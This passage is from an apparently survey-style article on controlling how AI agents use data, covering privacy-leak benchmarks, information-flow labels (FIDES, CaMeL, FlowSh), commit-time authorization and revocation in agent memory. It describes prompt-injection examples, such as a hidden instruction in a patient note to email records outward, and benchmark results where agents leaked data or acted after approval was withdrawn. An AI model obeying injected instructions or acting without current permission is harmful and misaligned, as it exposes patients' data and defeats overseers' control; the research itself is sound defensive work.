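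AgenticRei enforces obligations more weakly than prohibitions. When the engine permits an action with a duty attached, AgenticRei registers the duty with its deadline and adds the text of the duty to the tool's result for the agent to act on. If the agent doesn't perform the duty in time, the system raises an alarm. The duty is therefore again an instruction in the model's context. In the terms of *Distributed Usage Control*, it is observable but not controllable. Detecting a breach requires evidence of whether the agent performed the duty, and Joshi and colleagues propose a signed receipt from whoever the agent was required to report to or notify.

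Some duties can be carried out without the agent. In Lee and Lee's experiment, the gateway itself recorded the data's origin before releasing the answer in all ten applicable cases. It also made all seven expired copies unreadable.

AgenticRei is an early prototype that simulates credential verification and doesn't yet connect to production agent software. The published examples show what its policy language can express, but they don't show how the system performs under attack.

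### Rules that depend on context

The field filter's failure on free text illustrates a broader objection to fixed rules. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the type of information, the person it describes and the terms on which it is shared. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even though the wording is the same.

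Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyFlow* that no rule written in advance can cover every combination of these factors. In one of their test cases, an agent describes a patient's situation to a creditor as "medical hardship". The creditor is a hospital, so it can look up the clinical records behind this vague phrase. A gate that blocks diagnoses would let the phrase through, but a person or a capable model might see the problem.

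Without help, current agents often don't recognise that a recipient shouldn't see certain data. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks across email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes details of a background check that the hiring manager shouldn't see. The share of tasks with at least one such leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. The software around the model also affected the result, since Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 43.6% of tasks in another framework. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details but 84.7% of protected personal preferences, so they seem to recognise data that looks sensitive better than data that is sensitive because of who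 receives it.

These rates exaggerate the problem in everyday use because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They also didn't show the agents the privacy rules, so the test measures the agents' own judgement, not whether they follow rules. *Capable but Careless* (2026) attributes similar failures to agents including more information than the task requires. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

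A general instruction to protect privacy does little to prevent leaks. Staab and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,873 tasks in which new emails and notes arrive between steps. For the three models they tested with such an instruction, it changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it lowered the share for Gemini 3.8 Flash. By contrast, a specific policy had a large effect in *AgentPolicyForge*. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results fit the idea that models are much better at following a concrete rule than at working out an unstated one.

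Making the model reason in stages helps more. In PrivacyFlow, the model lists each piece of information it plans to send, considers what the recipient already knows and could infer, and revises the plan before acting. This cut the number of steps that leaked information by 53 to 80% across six models. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash took nearly four times as long, some models completed much less of their work, and GPT-5.4 asked a simulated user for approval in 89% of steps. The approved plan only guides the model that carries it out, so that model can still send something else. A gateway could enforce the approved list, but that would remove the flexibility Staab and colleagues wanted to keep for details the plan hadn't anticipated.

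*PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks, including AgentDAM (2025), for relying on automated checks such as judgements by other models. Guo and colleagues and Staab and colleagues also use models as judges, though both checked samples by hand.

Even an explicit rule is hard to follow when the protected fact is spread across a document. In *Doc-PP*, Jang, Chang and Lee (2026) told models not to disclose certain facts from business reports. One model, told not to reveal a company's Middle East revenue, read the region's share from a pie chart, found the total in the text and multiplied them. GPT-5.2 leaked the protected fact in 8.1% of cases when asked for it directly, and in 25.7% when asked for a summary that would naturally include it. Splitting each draft answer into single claims and checking every claim against the rule reduced Gemini 3 Flash's leaks on summary questions from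 64.6% to 30.5%, but the answers also left out more of what they should have included. A field filter would not have prevented the Middle East revenue leak, because neither the chart nor the total was secret. Stopping such an inference requires control over what the model produces from data it has already read.

### Models that redact and label

A model could read the text and leave the decision to fixed software. In the simplest version, a model removes sensitive passages before the agent sees a document. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested this on 514 essays and emails with 187 written policies. It broke each text into single facts and checked which of them a reader could still infer afterwards. Masking keywords removed only 36 to 52% of the sensitive facts. The most thorough method, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, removed 80.9% of them but kept only 37.6% of the harmless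 facts. At that rate, the hospital would lose most of the useful content of its notes and still release about a fifth of the sensitive facts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Alternatively, a model could label each document once, and a gate could then decide who receives it. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, built such a gate for an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people who might request them. The gate checks the requester's role, whether they are assigned to the patient, and the document's label, but does not read the wording of the request. With labels written by hand, it made all 2,520 decisions correctly. This again follows from the design, since a decision counted as correct if it matched the labels and the policy.

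They then had six models write the labels, one of them in two settings. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86% of documents, but matched the exact list of permitted roles for 23 to 80%. With these labels, the gate released 9 to 64 documents to people who shouldn't have had them, and wrongly refused 26 to 100 requests. When the same model labelled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 access decisions changed, so a clinic's access rules would depend partly on which run it kept.

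A document's text shows that it concerns a mental illness, but not whether this clinic lets nurses read such notes. Somebody has to decide that, and even a stronger model can't find the decision in the text unless it is written there. The models had some general guidance on roles but not the clinic's full policy, and Thornton and colleagues had no second human labeller for comparison, so part of the error may be ordinary disagreement. The models' output also varied between runs, and that finding holds regardless of whose labels are right.

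Thornton and colleagues also asked the models to judge 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. The researchers recommend, but have not yet tested, an arrangement in which models draft the descriptive labels, an accountable person approves who may receive what, and a gate enforces the result. At the hospital, a model would mark which notes mention HIV or contain a name, and a member of staff would decide which roles may read each kind. The gate would still release a note if the model had missed the mention of HIV or the name, unless the staff member caught the mistake.

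## Tracking data after a model has read it

Once a gate has released a note to the hospital's agent, the gate no longer controls how the contents are used. The agent can summarise the note, combine it with another patient's record and send the result to someone who had no right to open either. A filter on outgoing mail can miss facts that the model has reworded, so the mail system needs a record of the data used to write each message.

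An information-flow label is a mark on data that lists who may receive it, and software carries the label over to anything derived from the data. The high watermark in UCON is a simple version that uses levels such as "public" and "confidential" instead of recipients' names.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho may read document A, while Ben, Cho and Dev may read document B. An agent reads both and writes a summary. Only people who may read both documents may receive it:

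```text
readers(A)       = {Ana, Ben, Cho}
readers(B)       = {Ben, Cho, Dev}
readers(summary) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B) = {Ben, Cho}
```

The result is the same even if every fact in the summary came from A. Ana may read A, but she can't receive the summary, because B was in the agent's context when the agent wrote it.

### Why the labels have to be cautious

Nobody can tell from the summary whether B influenced it. As Schneider showed, information flow can't be determined from a single run. The summary could depend on B without containing a word from it, for example if the model left out a treatment because B reported that it had failed. Labelling software therefore assumes that everything in the context influenced the output.

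*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a less cautious method from earlier research. Software estimates which documents mattered to an answer, then has the model write the answer again with only those documents in its context. If the model writes the summary again from A alone, Ana is allowed to have it.

Even cautious labels miss some leaks. Suppose an agent looks up a pharmacy's opening hours only if a patient's record mentions HIV. The request contains nothing from the record, but an outsider who sees it and knows the agent's instructions can infer the diagnosis. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove, called explicit secrecy, doesn't cover this case. It compares two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that look the same to an outsider (written ≈). If g is the combined effect of the steps that the agent took, the two versions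 must still look the same afterwards:

```text
d₁ ≈ d₂  ⇒  g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)
```

Because g is the same on both sides, the guarantee covers the data that the steps move but not the agent's choice of steps. To cover the choice too, the system would have to block almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

### FIDES and CaMeL

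Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a planner, which is the software that assembles an agent's context, queries the model and passes on its tool calls. In FIDES, each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers, and an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The user's request is trusted, but an email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything derived from both.

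FIDES can apply two policies to a tool call:

- An action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.
- Data may go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

Suppose a patient's note contains a hidden instruction to email the patient list to an outside address. Both policies block the email, the first because the note is untrusted and the second because the recipient isn't a permitted reader. The second policy alone would still let the instruction trigger an email to a colleague who is allowed to see the list.

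With the first policy in force, a single untrusted email in the context would block every consequential action for the rest of the run. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. A request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague then works like this:

1. The planner's model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the emails and returns the name `#read_emails_0`.
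2. The model asks a second, isolated model to summarise `#read_emails_0`. The second model has no tools, and FIDES stores its summary in another variable.
3. The first model sends the second variable to the colleague without having read the emails or the summary.

An instruction hidden in one of the emails can spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it can't change the recipient or add a tool call.

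Some tasks require the planner's model to learn something from the data. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in the emails, the model must find out whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's reply to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy can then allow actions based on the reply, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. The planner's model can also open a variable and read all of it, but its context then becomes untrusted.

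CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also hides untrusted data in variables and uses an isolated model. Its planner writes the plan as a program. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can open a variable and accept the restrictions that follow. CaMeL is therefore poorly suited to a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the steps are in the data. Kolluri and colleagues consider the two systems' guarantees equal.

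### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. They paired each user task with every attack in the same setting and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policy checks, an ordinary planner carried out the attacker's goal 152 times and FIDES 21 times. Policy checks reduced both counts to zero. These counts exclude cases the benchmark misjudged.

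The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels could not miss an attack. A hospital doesn't have such a list and would have to treat all free text as untrusted, which makes it more important how much work an agent can still do under the policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

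| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables lets the agent complete some of the tasks that would otherwise fail because of the checks, except in the travel setting, where the policies allowed most of the tools anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. On average, FIDES's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary planner's under the same checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

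### Asking a person less often

When a call would break a policy, the software can ask a person to approve it instead of blocking it. Kolluri and colleagues say that many agents without labels already ask for approval before every consequential action, so they counted the approvals each kind of agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, a small model from 2025, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals, the same agent with labels needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. All three completed similar shares of the tasks.

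Prudentia gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The agent can also ask a person to endorse, or vouch for, a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

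These counts are based on the assumption that people approve the right things. A user who endorses the email without noticing a malicious eleventh job in it also approves that job.

### Labels on files

A label that exists only in an agent's context disappears when the agent saves its notes and starts a new conversation. Agents that write software also work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A single command can start other programs that read hundreds of files, and the text of the command doesn't show which files they read.

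Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with three commands:

1. Upload `report.txt` to an outside website.
2. Copy the confidential file `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. Upload `report.txt` to the same website.

The first and third commands are identical, but only the first is safe, so a fixed list of permitted commands can't separate them. Tether is a stateful policy engine, so its decisions depend on what has already happened. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, monitors the command's requests to the operating system, and works out which data moved where. It keeps the command's changes only if the policy allows them. The second command gives `report.txt` the label of `servers.csv`, so Tether blocks the third.

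As a precaution, if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether also treats the second file as containing data from the first. In tests on two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow. It also excludes actions that Tether can't trace in detail, such as database queries and the work of background services, though Tether can detect these actions and block them outright.

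*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shell that stores each label with the file on disk, so the label remains after the conversation ends or the computer restarts. FlowSh holds back a command's changes to files until the command has finished. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take back a request that has reached an outside server. The user can still approve an action that breaks the policy.

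Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks. A simulated approver answered every request and always decided correctly.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
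| FlowSh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The paper's headline reductions, by factors of 5.8 and 22.5, compare FlowSh with the permissive sandbox, which had to ask about every action it couldn't show to be safe. The reduction on office tasks is much smaller when FlowSh is compared with the simpler label system, though FlowSh completed far more of those tasks than that system did.

Without an approver, FlowSh blocked all 40 attacks, even though the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the injected text had reached it. But it completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. The drop was largest for tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data, which it completed in 21 of 27 runs with approvals and 6 of 27 without. Patient records with free-text notes are both confidential and untrusted, so a hospital would still need people to answer approval requests. Kim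 and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. No one has yet tested whether the extra information from FlowSh helps people decide better.

FlowSh also made tasks take 17 to 34% longer. A shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox.

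### Label creep

Labels spread because they can only become stricter, which is called label creep. One confidential record makes an agent's context confidential, and a file the agent then writes becomes confidential too. When another agent reads that file, its context also becomes confidential. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a better arrangement of agents can slow this spread.

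They simulated the spread of labels without using a language model. Most of their tests used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided among at least five agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received or passed on sensitive text stayed sensitive. The main measure was:

```text
utility loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label
               ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
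                                 all tool calls
```

They measured the cost of enforcement by the number of links between agents, since someone has to monitor each link.

Across nine networks, the loss was lower where more of the possible links existed, with a rank correlation of −0.96. It was higher where messages passed through more agents on average, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In a star-shaped network, for instance, every message goes through a coordinator, which picks up the sensitive label and passes it on. Using more agents reduced the loss, but the number of links in a fully connected network grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every network.

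The simulation assumes that every agent on a message's route becomes sensitive, which makes the correlations less surprising. The measure also counts every call under a sensitive label as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of these calls. The advice to keep sensitive tools together still seems sound. For example, the hospital could let one agent read records and have another, which never sees them, arrange meetings.

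No arrangement removed the loss entirely. Even in an ideal network, with exactly the links each task needed, the sensitive calls and everything that depended on them still counted toward the loss. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need declassification.

### Declassification

Declassification is a deliberate decision to let more people receive a piece of data than its label allows. Suppose the heart failure study finds that 18% of patients returned to hospital within a month. The figure comes from thousands of confidential records, so its label restricts it to people who may read all of them, and the institute could never publish it without declassification.

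A person, a model or a fixed program has to make the exception, and labels don't protect against a mistake in that decision. A member of staff may approve too readily, and a model may follow an instruction hidden in the text it is assessing. A fixed program is more predictable but needs a rule that fits the case. FIDES can use the size of an answer as such a rule, on the grounds that a yes or no carries little information. But a single yes or no can reveal something as sensitive as whether a patient has HIV, and an agent can learn much more by asking many such questions.

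Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Their agent asks for approval of each message instead of asking a person to permanently lift the restriction on the data.

A natural rule for statistics is to release a figure only if it is based on enough patients. A list of permitted readers isn't enough to enforce this rule because it doesn't include how many patients a figure is based on, but the database that calculates the figure can count them.

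### Rules about the records behind a result

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) proposes rules that a database applies to the records behind each row of a result. In the main example, an agent prepares a tax return. It reads a table of receipts, uses a model to estimate how much of each is a business expense, and writes the results to a table of expenses. US tax law limits the deduction for meals to 50%, so the administrator adds a rule to enforce this.

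The rule's source is the receipts table and its destination is the expenses table, so it applies whenever a query reads from receipts and writes to expenses. For each new expense, the database checks the receipt it came from. If the receipt is for a meal and the agent has claimed more than 50%, the database leaves the row out.

The example has two more rules. One cancels the query if an expense has no receipt with the same number, which stops the agent from claiming for a Porsche that nobody bought. The other removes any result based on only one person's receipts, unless the user is an administrator. Summers and Wu follow receipt number 3, for a meal, through all three rules. It passes the privacy rule because the agent is working for an administrator, and it passes the receipt-matching rule because the numbers match. It fails the tax rule, so the expense never enters the table.

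A database can calculate the same result in several ways, and a rule must not depend on which one it chooses. Suppose a result combines row t₁ with rows s₁ and s₂. The database might record this in either of two forms:

```text
t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂   =   t₁·(s₁ + s₂)
```

The forms are equivalent, but a rule that counted symbols would give four for the left and three for the right. Summers and Wu therefore define every rule on the expanded form on the left. Recording that form for every result would be slow, and earlier systems that tracked the origin of results slowed queries by 20% to a factor of 10,000. The new software, Passant, instead rewrites each query so that the database calculates the information needed to check the rule along with the answer. To check a minimum group size, it adds a count of the distinct patients whose data contributed to each row.

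Summers and Wu tested Passant on five database systems and found almost no slowdown on average. The exception in the detailed tests was a query that only checks whether a matching row exists. A database normally stops at the first match, but the rewritten query has to find every match.

Summers and Wu also had language models do the checking. In one test, models received 13 standard queries, the first 100 rows of each result and up to 32 simple rules, such as a maximum average quantity. Passant was always correct and was faster by orders of magnitude, whereas the models became less reliable as the number of rules grew. The test put the models at a disadvantage, because they may not have seen all the rows they needed to calculate an average. In another test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether each of 1,000 updates moved an item to a permitted next stage. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Passant made any mistakes,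 but Passant was about a hundred times faster. A model can therefore be accurate enough for a simple rule, but it is too slow for a database that answers thousands of queries a minute.

The method covers only "monotonic" queries, in which adding a record can never remove a row from the result. A search for patients who did not return to hospital is not monotonic, because a new admission can take a patient off the list. A readmission study is likely to need such searches.

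It also checks each query separately. Suppose the hospital requires every figure to be based on at least three patients. An agent asks how many of the 50 patients on a ward have HIV, then asks the same about 49 of them. Both answers meet the minimum, but the difference between them reveals the 50th patient's status. An earlier paper, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), lists workflows with several steps and outside tools among the problems still to solve. Once the agent has received an answer, the database's rules no longer apply to that answer, and only labels in the agent's own software can limit where the answer goes.

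### The hospital's four rules

These methods are most useful for enforcing the ban on passing the records on. Labels extend the ban to summaries, files and messages between agents, which a filter on the original records doesn't reach. However, the hospital would have to change a common setting. The systems described by Kolluri and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues let data out if the recipients are allowed to read it *or* if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. That setting is meant to stop outside attackers and treats the user as trustworthy, so if an analyst at the institute asked the agent to send the records to a drug company, the request could go through. The hospital needs the system to check the recipients of every message. FlowSh offers this as an option, though Kim and colleagues expect it to require more approvals.

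None of the systems carries out the duty to delete, but labels on files could make it much easier. FlowSh accepts custom labels, so the institute could use one that names the hospital's records as a source. On 31 January a program could then find every file with that label, including notes and summaries that an agent had saved under other names. Because files are labelled if they might contain data from the records, the program would also find files that contain none, and someone would have to decide whether to delete those.

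The duty to notify is similar. A shell that logs every read can detect when an agent opens an old copy of the records, which the hospital's gateway can't do. The institute would still have to connect that log to a program that sends the notices.

Labels do little to enforce the rule that the institute may use the records only for the heart failure study. Software can label data with a purpose and keep it out of other projects' folders, as Policy Zones does with Meta's data. But within the study's folder, an analyst could run the same query for the study or for a drug company, and the labels would be identical. Data Flow Control can block some uses the study would never need, such as linking the records to a billing table without the patient's consent, but it can't determine why an analyst ran a query.

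## Revoked permissions, delegation and policies drafted by agents

The controls described so far are mostly designed for permissions that stay the same while an agent works. But the hospital may withdraw an approval halfway through a task, the agent may hand part of its work to another agent, and an agent may draft the rules.

Suppose the institute needs the hospital's approval to publish a table of readmission rates. At 10:00 its agent reads the approval and starts formatting the table. At 10:05 the hospital finds an error in the records and withdraws the approval. At 10:10 the agent uploads the table to a public website, which checks that the file is complete and publishes it. UCON's ongoing checks are meant to catch a withdrawal like this, but they can stop the upload only if the website consults the hospital's decision point.

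### Checking permission at the moment of the effect

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization. The service that makes a lasting change must confirm the permission in the same indivisible step as the change, so that nothing can happen between the two. It needs a justification with up to five parts:

- a grant, such as the hospital's approval, which still stands and names this exact action;
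- premises, the facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of the table;
- dependencies, the earlier steps that had to finish, such as a statistician's review;
- a binding, which shows that the upload matches the approved file and destination;
- eligibility, which means that nobody has cancelled this run of the agent.

The grant and the binding are compulsory, and the service's policy states which of the others apply. If x is the current situation together with the proposed action, and C is the set of justifications on offer, the rule is:

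```text
CTA(x, C)  ≡  there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J)
```

One valid justification is enough, so the upload can go ahead if a second approver's permission still stands. But all the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the hospital approves version 7 of the table, later approves version 8, and then withdraws its approval of version 8. A service that checks the approval and the version number separately will find that the approval of version 7 is still valid and that version 8 is current, so it will publish version 8 even though nobody currently approves it.

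Similar failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases the approval had never covered what the product did, for example because the user had approved a command without seeing all of its arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a new version of an approved script.

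The main experiment tested how agents respond to such changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks, and their instructions said that they could make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, the experimenters withdrew the approval or changed another fact that it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often it completed the task without authority when the service did not check:

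| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped only models that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

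When the service applied the rule, no unauthorized change went through, which follows from the design. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and published the results. After approval was silently withdrawn, all 12 runs published to the live site when the service ignored approvals, and none of the 12 did when it checked them. In 11 of the 12 refused runs, the agent instead published to a test site, which the instructions had named as a fallback and which had its own approval.

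A benchmark that scores only the finished task would miss whether an agent still had permission to act. On three customer service tasks from τ-bench, the official scorer gave full marks for changes that agents made when they no longer had the customer's permission.

The website and the hospital's approval service belong to different organisations, so no single step can cover both. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which permits one exact action once and then expires. The website uses up the reservation in the same step as the upload. If the hospital withdraws its approval after issuing the reservation, the upload can still happen until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but causes more failures. In one test with 16 simultaneous requests, almost none finished within a tenth of a second.

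### The cost of asking every time

Lee and Lee found that checking an agreement before every tool call added about 20 milliseconds per call. They measured this in a test environment using the Eclipse connector, with their own program making the decisions.

| Method | Time added over 50 calls | First refusal after revocation | Decisions permitted after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every call | 1,019 ms | after 34 ms | 0 |
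| Reuse each answer for five seconds | 2 ms | after 5,025 ms | 99 |
| Check every call, but read only the agreement | not measured | none within 30 s | 439 |

Caching answers for reuse removed nearly all of the delay but let the agent keep using a permission that no longer existed, and 591 decisions went through this way with a 30-second cache. The bottom row shows an easier mistake to make, which is checking only the agreement. The connector records revocations in a separate register, so a program that reads only the agreement misses them.

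Lee and Lee consider a one-second delay over 50 steps significant, but it seems modest for a language model, which often takes longer than that to write a single tool call. The counts of permitted decisions also depend on the test program's speed of about 20 requests a second. An agent might make only one or two calls in five seconds, but one query can return thousands of patient records, so the hospital has good reason to check all calls for such data.

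### Records the agent has already read

Revocation doesn't remove records from the agent's context, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly excludes information already disclosed from the guarantee of commit-time authorization.

Memory makes the problem last longer, because many agents save notes for later sessions. The model writes most of these notes itself. When a patient withdraws consent, the agent may already have summarised the patient's ward and used that summary to list unusual cases. Deleting the original record leaves both notes in place. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that this is a general weakness, since forgetting usually changes one copy of a record but leaves the summaries and search indexes derived from it.

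Some memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid and keep them for the history instead of deleting them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems respect the mark. They stored a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent act on the answer. In one scenario, the old policy allowed sharing personal information with outside vendors and the new one prohibited it.

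Two configurations returned the revoked policy and ranked it above its replacement every time. Agents then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The model saw both policies but not the marks showing which was revoked, so it couldn't tell which was current. Telling it to ignore superseded facts helped little, and the rate was still 37.2%. A filter that removed revoked records before the model saw them reduced the rate to zero. One of the two systems, mem0, has this filter on by default, but Shen and colleagues had switched it off. The filter only works if revoked records are marked, but when Shen and colleagues supplied the contradiction in plain text, mem0 and two other systems stored both policies and marked neither as revoked.

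A memory system could instead rank revoked notes lower. Shu (2026), in *Authority Before Utility*, compared the two methods using a score of this kind:

```text
score = usefulness − penalty × revoked        (revoked = 1 or 0)
```

A revoked note that is ranked lower rather than removed can still reach the model if it is useful enough to outweigh the penalty or if the prompt has room for it. On 185 test questions, the error rate was 19.66% with ranking and 4.04% with removal. Almost all of the difference came from forgotten facts that reappeared in answers. The test used one small model with correct marks already supplied, and it replaced a planned experiment that Shu had abandoned because of flaws in the set-up. Removal also freed space for current notes, which may explain part of the gain.

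Related notes are hard to delete because somebody has to find them first. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets, each of which left clues in an agent's memory. Even after a model had chosen ten further messages to delete, a reader could recover 39 to 76% of the secrets from what remained.

### Making derived notes unreadable

Encryption can remove the need to find every note. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe Linera, which encrypts each note under a key computed from the keys of everything the model had in its context when it wrote the note:

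```text
key(note) = HKDF( key(parent 1), ..., key(parent m), F(S, tag) )
```

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, S is a master secret, and the tag identifies the note. To forget a source, Linera changes S so that nobody can compute that source's key again. This also makes it impossible to compute the keys of all notes derived from the source, including copies in old backups.

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on ten long conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B writing the memory. An attacker with every stored file and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each note had its own independent key, and none with Linera.

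The cost is that Linera also destroys notes that contain nothing from the forgotten source. If a note depends on f messages and the user forgets a share p of all messages at random, the note survives with a probability of about:

```text
(1 − p)^f
```

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a note that depends on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one that depends on 100 has only a 37% chance. In the tests, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of notes when the model wrote them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The model can rewrite the lost notes from the surviving messages, with one call for each affected session or group of messages.

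This would help an honest institute carry out a patient's request and would protect the patient if somebody later stole the institute's computers. It would not protect the hospital from the institute itself, which could copy the master secret before forgetting anything. Linera also can't affect text that has already left the system, or a second source that contains the same fact.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect revoked sources when an agent uses its memory. Each source has a counter, and each derived note stores the counters of its sources. In the paper's example, an agent summarises an invoice while the invoice's counter is 0. The user later finds that the invoice is forged and revokes it, which raises the counter to 1. When the agent retrieves the summary, the stored 0 doesn't match the invoice's counter, so the software no longer relies on the summary's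 label. The counters are stored outside the agent's saved states, so restoring an old state can't undo the revocation.

The design, which nobody has yet implemented, is meant to stop an agent from acting on bad information, for instance by paying the forger. It doesn't guarantee that readable notes stay confidential. If a patient has withdrawn consent, the software would also have to keep the summary out of the model's context.

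Shared memory needs rules about who may read it, as well as rules about revocation. In *MemArena* (2026), telling the small model Qwen3-8B who was asking did not make it withhold anything, and it leaked memories in 94 to 98% of the cases where it should have refused. *GateMem* (2026) found that current designs struggle to be useful, control access and forget on request at the same time. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes attaching labels, grants and rules for derived data to a memory for as long as it exists, much like the information-flow labels on files.

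### Passing work to another agent

An agent often divides a task among sub-agents, each of which needs some authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed credential in which a user states which agent acts for them and what it may do. The credential extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which websites already use to let one service access another on a user's behalf. The delegated agent credential for data spaces is similar and passes the parent agent's limits down to its sub-agents.

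A narrow credential limits what a sub-agent can request, but the agent that created it can still pass it other data. Suppose the institute's main agent may read ages and diagnoses, and gives a sub-agent a credential for ages only. If the main agent pastes a list of diagnoses into the sub-agent's prompt, the sub-agent gets them without making a request that the hospital's decision point could refuse. The main agent might do this without malice, by including more background than the task requires.

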